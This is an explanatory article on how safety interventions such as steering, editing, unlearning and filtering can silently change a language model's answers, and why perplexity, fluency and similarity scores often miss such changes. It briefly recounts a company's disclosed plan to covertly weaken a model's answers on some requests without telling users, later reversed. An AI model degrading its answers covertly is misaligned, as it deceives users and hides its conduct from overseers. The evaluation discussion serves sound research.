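# Detecting when a safety intervention silently changes what a language model says

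## The interventions, the usual checks and four ways an answer can change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers can try to make such a model safer by changing its workings after training, changing its training data, or putting a filter between the model and its users. An intervention is any such deliberate change aimed at one behaviour. The baseline model is the same model without the change, and a side effect is any difference in the output that the developer did not intend. Side effects are easy to spot when the text collapses into repetition, but much harder when the model still writes clean, confident prose and only the content has changed.

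In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 and disclosed an invisible intervention on requests about building frontier language models. The release document, quoted on the weblog of the software developer Willison (2026), said the company would make the model less effective on these requests through prompt modification, steering or light fine-tuning, with no sign to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and a day after the release, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had apologised and would make the intervention visible. Under Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), such requests in the company's apps go to a less capable model and the user gets a notice.

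Anthropic knew that it was weakening some answers, but nobody knows about an ordinary side effect until someone looks for it, and those who look often find one. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, steered three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found statistically significant shifts in features such as formality, ambiguity and use of evidence in 424 of 495 tests.

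### What the interventions alter

Activation steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, as they are. It acts while the model writes. At each layer of the network every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activation or hidden state *h*, and steering adds a fixed direction *v* to that list. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the basic rule, which in its simplest notation is

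$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α is the steering strength. Adarsh and colleagues obtained *v* by a common recipe. They ran the model on a set of questions, each paired once with an answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer, recorded the activation at the last token, and subtracted one average from the other. A positive α then pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 gives back the baseline model. The addition takes place at every token the model generates, including tokens that have nothing to do with the behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a bias term inside the layer, so steering amounts to a temporary edit of the weights that one can turn up, down or off.

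Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it states a chosen fact differently. The developer supplies a prompt and the completion it should now have. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the prompt "The current British Prime Minister is" with the target "Rishi Sunak". Developers may want such edits because facts change; Sunak, for example, left office in 2024. A good edit also changes the model's answer when asked who is married to the Prime Minister, but not when asked who the Chancellor is.

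Unlearning also works on a trained model, and aims to stop it from showing some body of knowledge, such as laboratory methods relevant to biological weapons. Developers usually use a "forget set" of material to remove and a "retain set" of material to keep. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights towards two goals at once. Activations on the retain set should stay the same, while those on the forget set should turn at right angles to their old direction, which scrambles the information that later layers receive. Neither goal specifies what the model should write instead, so a refusal, a vague reply, a made-up answer and gibberish could all satisfy them.

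Developers can filter a model's data before training, or its requests and outputs afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes removing documents from the training data as increasingly common at frontier companies. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of suspect biological terms and flagged any document that contained two or more of them. Their strict version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final training phase to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones, so this phase lost about 5% of its documents instead of over 9%. For filtering after training, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes safety classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect a restricted task or a harmful output. When one fires, the request goes to another model, which changes the text the user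 receives without changing the original model's weights.

To measure the effect of filtering training data, researchers must train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered data as a baseline. Other interventions are easier to compare because researchers can switch steering off or keep a copy of a model from before an edit. In *Deep Ignorance*, a large project by academic standards, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is still small next to commercial models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing short passages as well as whole documents, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the researchers could not afford models big enough to show the dangerous kind. Controlled comparisons of the other interventions mostly use small models too, often between 2 and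 14 billion parameters.

### The checks that developers usually report

After an intervention, the developer first measures success on the target behaviour. For steering, a classifier or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to rate outputs) decides whether the wanted trait is present. For unlearning, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists two measures: word overlap between the model's output and the forgotten text, and the probability the model assigns to that text. For editing, one common score, using the formula in *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A developer can compute this score without having the model generate any text.

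Next comes perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

so a text in which a language model finds every next token likely has a low perplexity. The probabilities need not come from the model under test. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, took them from a separate model, since the intervention might have distorted the original model's own. They also warn that trivially repetitive text can score well.

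A fluency score rates how natural and grammatical a text is, regardless of whether it is true or relevant. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge give each response two separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, one for fluency and one for whether it addressed the instruction. Researchers who study knowledge editing typically calculate fluency instead from the frequencies of word pairs and triples, which makes it chiefly a test for repetition. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) lists fluency among five common scores for edits, along with accuracy on the edited prompt, accuracy on rephrasings, carry-over to related questions and preservation of unrelated facts.

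Last, developers run a multiple-choice benchmark, most often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad exam of general knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* names three others in common use, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC. Developers take a stable score as evidence that the model has kept its abilities. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) treats any MMLU score at or above the original as a pass. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports MMLU for comparability with older work but advises against it as a measure of usefulness, and adds a head-to-head comparison in which a judge scores the answers of the altered and the original model. Testing is getting broader. Yang and colleagues assembled fifteen measures for steering, including mathematics, social bias and refusals, because earlier test suites each covered only a few.

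### Four kinds of change

As a working definition, an answer's meaning has changed if a careful reader who sees the question, the baseline answer and the altered answer finds a difference in the topic, in whether the question is answered, in the reasons, or in the facts asserted. A difference in wording or length alone does not count.

In this made-up example, the question is "Can someone with a penicillin allergy take amoxicillin?" and the baseline answer is "No. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so it can trigger the same reaction." Each altered answer below is fluent.

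| What has changed | Altered answer |
|---|---|
| The topic | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, after mould had contaminated a dish in a London laboratory." |
| Whether the question gets an answer | "Allergies to antibiotics differ from person to person, and a doctor will weigh several factors before choosing a treatment." |
| The reasons | "No. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so it can trigger the same reaction." |
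| The facts | "Yes. Amoxicillin is not a penicillin, so it will not trigger the same reaction." (**False.** Amoxicillin is a penicillin.) |

The answer with the altered reason is perhaps the easiest to approve by mistake, because its verdict is right and amoxicillin is an antibiotic. But the same reasoning would rule out every antibiotic, so a patient who believed it might refuse safe drugs. The false answer is the most dangerous of the four, and it keeps most of the baseline's words.

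These kinds of change overlap somewhat. The sentence about Fleming also leaves the question unanswered, but it counts as a change of topic because its subject is different. An evasive answer stays on the subject and reads like a reply, but leaves out what the person wanted to know without openly refusing. The false answer also reverses the verdict, because the verdict was based on the fact.

Whether any of these changes is a side effect depends on what the developer intended. The evasive reply would be the intended result, or close to it, if the developer had steered the model away from individual medical advice, but a side effect if the developer had steered it to be more polite. Similarly, the editor wants the answer about the Prime Minister's spouse to change as a consequence of the edit, but a different Chancellor would be damage. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes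 only what it should, and semantic fidelity is the degree to which the output keeps the content that should stay. Both require someone to specify in advance what should change and what should stay.

It can be hard to tell whether a change was intended. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) note in *RippleBench* that some spread is unavoidable in unlearning, because a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments unless those are removed too. Other spread is accidental, such as when two topics are both affected because they often appeared together in the training data. A developer who decides which changes were intended only after reading the outputs will be tempted to say they all were.

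### Two ways to miss a change

Rinberg and colleagues offer a small piece of notation that helps here. Write θ for the baseline model, θ′ for the altered one, *c* for a concept that a set of questions probes, and *U* for whatever score the evaluator uses. The measured change is

$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

They use it for knowledge, with *U* as accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the form is general. An evaluator who reports "no change" has found that this quantity is near zero for one choice of *U* and for the concepts tested. The evaluator can miss a real change if *U* doesn't measure it or if it affects a concept that wasn't tested.

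A change goes undetected through *U* when the score is the same whether or not the change has happened. For example, a test that records only whether the answer begins with "Yes" or "No" catches the false answer about amoxicillin but passes the one with the bad reason. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about evaluations that reduce a response to one token, because two models can agree on that token but differ in how they justify, hedge or elaborate. Word overlap can also miss a change. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) observes that low overlap with the correct answer, which looks like success after unlearning, cannot distinguish a model that properly abstains from one that fluently makes something up.

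A change goes undetected through *c* when the test lacks the prompts that would reveal it, however good the instrument is. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this is normal in unlearning tests, which cover the forget set and a generic benchmark such as MMLU but not the topics in between. For example, removing virology may damage what a model knows about allergies, and a team that checked only virology and MMLU could miss the damage. To fill the gap, Rinberg and colleagues retrieved the Wikipedia topics nearest to each removed one and generated questions about those. All eight unlearning methods they tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced accuracy on topics close to the target, although earlier work that scored the same methods on MMLU had reported minimal loss.

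The choice of prompts matters just as much when the detection method is sensitive and stays the same. Pope and colleagues sorted prompts into groups, had a language model describe how an edited model's answers in each group differed from the baseline's, and then tested each description blind on answers that had not been used to write it. With prompts about attitudes and personality, an average of 41 out of 135 descriptions held up. With prompts from BOLD, a collection designed to draw out stereotypes, about 37 out of 50 did. The comparison is rough because the groups differ in size and make-up, but the intervention was the same in both cases.

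The two failures need different fixes. If the scoring method missed the change, an evaluator who kept the outputs can score them again with a better method, even months later. If the test lacked the prompts that would have revealed the change, there are no outputs to score, and someone has to think of those prompts and run them on both models.

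## What perplexity and fluency scores can and cannot register

Perplexity is the standard check for damage in steering research, as Macocco and colleagues note. It is attractive because it takes little compute and needs no answer key. Whether it rises when an answer's meaning changes depends on which model computes the probabilities and which text it scores.

### Two measurements under one name

Perplexity is calculated from a text, *x*, and the probabilities that a model, *q*, gives its tokens. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is easier to work with. It is the average surprise per token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. If *q* gave every token in *x* a probability of 1, the log-perplexity would be 0 and the perplexity 1, the best possible score.

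Evaluators use this formula in two ways. For what one might call fixed-text perplexity, *q* is the altered model and *x* is the same text before and after the intervention, usually human-written prose. A rise means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary writing. For output perplexity, *q* is an outside model and *x* is whatever the altered model wrote. A rise means the altered model's prose has become harder for the outside model to predict.

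The altered model generates no text in a fixed-text test, so the test cannot directly detect an evasive answer or a drift off topic. It detects a changed fact only if the fixed text happens to depend on that fact. Output perplexity uses the model's own answers, but it penalises a falsehood only to the extent that the outside model assigns the words a low probability. If the evaluator scores the answer without the question, a well-written answer to some other question may receive no extra penalty.

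### What one wrong word costs

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and an intervention replaces one of them with a token that is 2.5 nats more surprising, or about one-twelfth as likely. The average surprise rises by 2.5/100 = 0.025 nats, so perplexity is multiplied by exp(0.025), or about 1.025. A perplexity of 14.00 becomes 14.35. The rise is the same 2.5% whether the new token is an odd synonym or a word that reverses the claim. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, it would be 0.25%.

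In practice, a reversal may raise perplexity even less, because the formula scores each token given the ones before it. Once an answer about penicillin allergy has begun with "Yes", the false statement that amoxicillin is not a penicillin may well be a more likely continuation than the truth.

Researchers routinely accept larger rises than this. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which sets out an audit for unlearning, allows fixed-text perplexity to rise by up to 10% on both the retained data and the test data, and passes any model whose perplexity falls. A 10% rise is 0.095 nats per token. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of edited facts, measures perplexity on 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia prose. Over a text of that length, a 10% rise totals about 6,700 nats, enough to make some 2,700 tokens twelve times less likely. If those tokens were mostly names, dates and quantities, the model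 could lose many facts and still pass.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steered Llama models towards values such as fairness or tradition, so that another model could combine the resulting comments into an answer that reflects several viewpoints. Steering raised the perplexity of the generated text from 13.98 to 16.05, which they describe as "minimal degradation". This is a rise of 15%, or 0.14 nats per token. In a 100-token comment, five or six reversed claims at 2.5 nats each would produce the same rise, but so would slightly awkward phrasing throughout, and the two perplexity figures can't distinguish between these cases. An average can also hide wide variation. The gibberish rate ranged from zero for comments steered towards spirituality to 11.8% for those steered towards truthfulness.

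### A wrong copy with a near-perfect score

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging can hide an error almost completely. In its task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string. Only one answer is right, so there is no dispute about whether the meaning has changed.

The proof needs several assumptions. The model must be a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Its method of encoding token order must meet a technical condition, which most common methods do. It must always write the more probable symbol, a rule called greedy decoding. No probability may fall to zero, so there is a limit on how surprising one token can be. Finally, there must be an infinite string α whose first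 *N* bits the model copies correctly for every *N*, always giving the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. An earlier theorem says that if two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost equal.
2. Take the first *N* bits of α and flip one of them. Call the new string β. The two differ in a share 1/*N* of their positions, which is as small as one likes if *N* is large.
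3. The output probabilities therefore hardly move, and a model asked to copy β writes α instead. The copy has one wrong bit.
4. To get the log-perplexity, take the probability that the model gave to each correct bit of β. On all but one bit the model was right and about as confident as before. On the flipped bit it was badly wrong, but the ceiling limits that one penalty, and the average divides it by *N*.

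As *N* grows, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied β approaches that of the correctly copied α. If the model copies α with complete certainty, both approach zero. For example, suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives probability 0.999 to the correct value of each bit. The 999 correct bits together contribute about 1.0 nat and the wrong one contributes 6.9, so the average is 0.0079 nats per bit. The perplexity is then 1.008, close to the minimum of 1.

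Veličković and colleagues checked the result on a small Transformer trained only to copy and on Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 4B. They used a string of zeros as α and the same string with a final 1 as β. As the strings got longer, the chance of copying β correctly fell sharply while the two perplexities converged. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its turn.

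The theorem covers little beyond copying. It establishes that some wrongly copied string exists once the input is long enough, but not how often a model will encounter one, and it does not address interventions. If the model samples its words at random, as chatbots usually do, the result holds only when the model is confident enough to produce the whole string without a stray error and the string is long enough for the two sets of probabilities to be nearly equal.

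The division by *N* does carry over to a long medical answer with one reversed word, though, whether or not the rest of the proof does. Veličković and colleagues point out that their results on copying rest mainly on this averaging. They mention a partial remedy, a variant called LongPPL that averages over far fewer tokens and so smooths away less. More training on the same kind of loss may not help, because they also prove that the training signal from the miscopied string vanishes where the loss on α goes to zero.

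### A less accurate model with a better score

Averaging is only part of the trouble, because perplexity also mixes up how often a model is right with how sure it is. To separate the two, Veličković and colleagues imagine a model that chooses between two options and always has the same confidence, 1 − γ, in its choice. If it is right a share *a* of the time, then

$$\log \text{PPL} = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

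Each right answer adds −log(1 − γ) to the loss and each wrong answer adds −log γ. For a confident model, the first term is small and the second is large. The following example applies the formula to an invented intervention that makes a model both less accurate and less confident.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
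| Altered model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.65 |

The altered model makes twice as many mistakes as the baseline but has lower perplexity. Nearly all of the baseline's log-perplexity comes from the 10% of its answers that are wrong, at 6.9 nats each. If the baseline kept its confidence of 0.999, it would need an accuracy of about 92.8% to match the altered model's perplexity. An evaluator who passes any model whose perplexity has fallen would pass the altered model and might report an improvement.

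A real model's confidence varies, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that often no single value of γ fits real data. So they looked for the same effect in a trained model. They trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy every 100 steps and compared each copy's perplexity with its accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

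Parity is a toy problem, and the comparison was between successive stages of one small model, not between a baseline and its altered version. Still, the pattern suggests that a perplexity comparison is more trustworthy when the test text resembles the model's training data, and less so when users will ask for something different.

### Repetition, plain prose and fluency

The results so far concern how well a model predicts a correct text. Macocco and colleagues instead studied output perplexity and asked whether it tracks how natural the writing is. They used four small models, three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf, and in a separate task tried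 to make them less toxic.

They compared a plain instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on example sentences, and three kinds of activation steering. For each combination of concept, method and model, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from vague prompts such as "Tell a story". They measured perplexity with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. A larger OLMo2 model rated fluency from 0 to 2, in fair agreement with human raters.

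Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero. Some of their examples show why.

| Text | Output perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about the carrot as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

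Repetition lowers perplexity because after two or three rounds a language model can easily predict the next "carrot", and every further round pulls the average down. The question about the carrot's sound is good English, but it is short and puts a word in an unusual place. With so little context, each new word is hard to predict, and there are no easy tokens to lower the average. Fine-tuned models often scored badly for a similar reason, since they had learned to write ornate little stories. Perplexity alone therefore can't distinguish clean prose from repetition, or nonsense from an unusual style.

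The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The repeated carrot text has 3 different words out of 18, a ratio of 0.17, while the question has 6 out of 7, or 0.86. Across the same 48 combinations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It worked because the steered models mostly failed by repeating the target concept. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough to detect the subtler damage done by better methods.

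Type-token ratio is not sensitive to meaning. In the earlier penicillin example, the correct baseline answer has a ratio of 1.00 and the false answer has 0.93, only because the false answer uses "not" twice.

Even a perfect measure of fluency would not solve this problem, because fluency by definition excludes truth and relevance. The fluency judge in this study was told to disregard relevance, completeness and informativeness, so it should give all four altered answers about amoxicillin full marks.

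A high fluency score can also mean that the intervention did very little. On the base models, steering introduced the target concept but greatly reduced fluency. On the instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, fluency stayed near the maximum of 2, but the continuations were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. An evaluator who saw only the fluency scores might conclude that steering is safe on instruction-tuned models, although it mostly failed to work in this experiment. No method did well at everything. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at introducing a concept but worse at removing toxicity.

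### An alarm for broken models

Perplexity is still good at detecting a model that has broken down altogether. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit with ROME, a method that edits one fact by changing the weights of a single layer, could sometimes wreck a model. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take far too long, so they proposed perplexity as a faster substitute.

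The researchers collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and the web, with smaller sets of 1,000 and 50 for quick checks. To test whether perplexity on this fixed text tracks performance, they edited three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to produce 23 versions of each, ranging from normal perplexity to complete collapse, and ran them on standard benchmarks. Higher perplexity generally went with worse performance. They then tested single ROME edits separately and flagged any that raised perplexity above 1,000, compared with normal values between 37 and 68. They flagged 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B. The worst-affected version of each model scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests.

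The checks that editing researchers normally used could miss such a collapse, as two contrasting edits to GPT-2 XL show. One attributed a product called Motion to Microsoft instead of Apple, and the other placed Vanderbilt University in Toronto instead of Nashville.

| Measure | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text perplexity (68.39 before editing) | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| Fluency, from word pairs and triples | 612.29 | 642.65 |
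| Unrelated fact preserved (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy on a common-sense test (0.71 before, 0.50 by chance) | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The Motion edit ruined the model but lowered its fluency score by only about 5%, because gibberish is not always repetitive. The ruined model also passed the check on unrelated facts, which the healthy model failed. Only perplexity correctly distinguished the two. But the Vanderbilt column shows the limit of perplexity, which did not change after an edit meant to make the model place an American university in Canada.

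Yang, Sun and colleagues intend perplexity to catch drastic changes, not to rank models precisely. In their own data, after 107 ordinary edits in a row with another method, MEMIT, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B rose from 37 to 100, a tenth of the alarm level. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. A stricter threshold would have caught this case, since perplexity nearly tripled, but nobody has a threshold that separates harmless rises from harmful ones in general.

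*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses the 50-sentence set to check edited models for collapse, as does *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits. Benz and colleagues tested three false edits on GPT-2 XL. Perplexity stayed normal after the edits that placed Sri Lanka south of Australia and made Paris the capital of Germany, but it rose fiftyfold after the edit that placed China in Antarctica. The China claim is no more false than the other two. Perplexity rose because "China" is a single token at the start of the prompt, which makes one term in ROME's formula almost zero and the change to the weights enormous. With a corrected version of ROME, perplexity stayed normal after the China edit too.

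In unlearning, the evidence for perplexity is a little more favourable. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning, using multiple-choice questions based on three groups of Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, and the groups with larger falls in accuracy also had larger rises in perplexity. This is only an encouraging sign, because it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

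*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) classifies damage by whether correct answers lose their rank, and uses perplexity as a separate check. In one run, every correct answer kept its rank, but a rise in perplexity showed that the model had become less fluent. In another, unlearning multiplied perplexity by more than 10^53, so the damage was obvious.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points to the same pattern in small models compressed by storing them at reduced numerical precision, which saves memory but can damage what they know. Perplexity clearly identified the unusable versions, but it gave no usable threshold for when a model had lost the ability to define a rare word it could still write. This is because perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and most words in ordinary text are common.

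Perplexity can also help set the steering strength. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) increased the strength until output perplexity and repetition began to rise steeply, then chose a strength just below that point. They also added safeguards against incoherent text, such as restoring each activation to its original length after steering and penalising repeated words. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30.

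A perplexity limit like this keeps the prose readable but still allows the content to change a lot. In one of their examples, the unsteered model responded to the prompt "Keep in mind this" by explaining how to build custom controls in Visual Studio. With full steering towards fear, it wrote about a walk in dark woods after a bear attack. With steering on about half the tokens, it wrote about being afraid of dying of COVID. The fear was intentional, and the change of subject may have been an acceptable side effect, but the perplexity limit could not have detected that change.

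## Comparing the meaning of two answers automatically

Several methods compare the altered answer with the baseline answer, and most give a higher score the more closely the two texts agree. Perplexity and fluency scores do not make this comparison.

### Word overlap

The simplest method counts the words the two answers share. Recall is the share of the baseline's words that appear in the altered answer, and precision is the share of the altered answer's words that appear in the baseline. BLEU, the best-known score for machine translation, is based on precision and also counts runs of several words. ROUGE, a score for summaries, is based on recall.

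The baseline answer about amoxicillin has 12 words. The answer with the bad reason and the false answer each keep ten of them, so their recall is 0.83. A faithful paraphrase, such as "They should avoid it, since the drug belongs to the family they are allergic to", keeps only "it" and "the", so its recall is 0.17. The sentence about Fleming also scores 0.17, because it keeps "a" and "penicillin". A developer who set the pass mark at 0.5 would approve both misleading answers and reject both the paraphrase and the sentence about Fleming.

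Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give a similar example from translation. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) explains that this happens because BLEU matches words without regard to how much each contributes to the meaning, so replacing "No" with "Yes" lowers the score no more than replacing "a" with "an".

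### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes the usual steps. Software splits each text into tokens, runs them through a language model, pools the results into one vector per text, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

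$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 usually means that the texts have little to do with each other. This method can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but it is poor at detecting small edits that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about research grants, one with "may very well be available" and the other with "may be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

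Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small embedding model (80 million parameters) on 8,327 passages. For each passage, a language model had written an altered copy, which changed one fact (magnesium became beryllium, for example) and little else, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. The embedding model rated the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites.

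Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in actual use that was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction's similarity to the original fell below 0.60, as a sign that its meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, all of which scored at least 0.83. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well inside the range of the broken ones. Changed quantities and changes from "must" to "should" scored higher than negations did. Frias also tested the default settings of a popular software tool that marks an answer correct if it is similar enough to a reference answer. Depending on the embedding model, the tool accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers.

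Frias argues against concluding that embeddings can't represent negation or facts at all. People reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing nearly all of the words, so a test built from such examples mixes up meaning with wording. To separate the two, Frias built a small set of texts in which reversals and faithful versions overlapped equally in wording with the original. Across nine embedding set-ups, the chance that a faithful version scored higher than a reversal ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the most direct comparison, the best two set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90. The exact figures are uncertain because each cell of the design had only ten pairs, all generated by one language model.

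Adeola's 99.58% needs the same caution, because the faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, while the altered copies kept almost every word. The result shows that wording affects similarity more than facts do when the two conflict. The gap narrowed for the shorter rewrites but never closed. On ordinary sentence pairs with less lopsided wording, the same model's similarity scores averaged 0.52 when one sentence implied the other and 0.30 when the two contradicted each other. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording prompts, likewise reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between embedding similarity and a model judge's verdicts on whether two texts meant the same.

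*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an embedding model's handling of negation by training it on synthetic examples. Adeola's retrained model ranked the faithful rewrite first in 29% of cases, up from 0.42% before retraining, but it became worse at recognising when one sentence implies another because it had learned to penalise any missing detail.

Similarity scores can mislead someone checking an intervention because they depend on how much of the answer is reworded. A knowledge edit may change only one name, so the score stays high even though the fact is wrong. If steering rewords the whole answer, the score falls even when every fact stays the same.

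### BERTScore

BERTScore compares the texts token by token. Each token gets its own vector, which depends on the words around it. Every token in the baseline answer *x* is then paired with the most similar token in the altered answer *y*, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Doing the same from the other side gives the precision, and the final score combines the two:

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i\in x}\max_{y_j\in y}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j\in y}\max_{x_i\in x}\cos(x_i,y_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

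"Imported" can now match "foreign", which solves the problem with the cars, but "Tuesday" can also match "Monday". Zhang and colleagues reported this weakness themselves. One translation in their data had "English" where the reference had "the German language". Among 560 translations ranked by similarity to a reference, human raters ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven" to "eight" changed the score by 0.28%.

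In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote conclusions for medical reviews, once from the correct studies and once from versions with negated findings. The average BERTScore was similar in both cases, between 0.835 and 0.855 with the correct evidence and between 0.840 and 0.845 with the negated evidence. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) found that BERTScore can also stay high when facts are missing. A language model reconstructed BBC news articles after most of the text had been removed, and people checked which facts remained. At the harshest setting, about 3% of the facts survived, yet BERTScore was still near 0.84. Across all settings, however, the score did track the share of surviving facts, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

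A score of 0.84 sounds high, but BERTScore rarely uses the lower part of its scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling it so that the average for random pairs of sentences, *b*, becomes zero:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

The raw and rescaled figures in their paper imply that *b* is about 0.83 for the model they use for English. With that value, a raw score of 0.84 rescales to roughly 0.06. If the two later studies used a comparable model, their "high" scores were barely above those of unrelated sentences.

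Reporting recall and precision separately also helps. Zhang and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of how well shortened texts kept their meaning. Recall had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, and precision only 0.36.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment test uses a classifier trained on pairs of sentences. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier outputs the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (usually called "neutral"). Unlike a similarity score, the result depends on which text is the premise. In Adeola's example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but the second does not imply the first. Running the test in both directions therefore gives more information than running it once.

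| Does the baseline imply the altered answer? | Does the altered answer imply the baseline? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The content is the same |
| Yes | No | The altered answer leaves something out |
| No | Yes | The altered answer adds something |
| No | No | The answers conflict, or each contains something the other lacks |

The answer with the bad reason shows why the second direction matters. Penicillins are antibiotics, so a classifier with the baseline as its premise may well label "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so it can trigger the same reaction" as entailed. In the reverse direction, the label should be neutral, because an antibiotic is not necessarily a penicillin.

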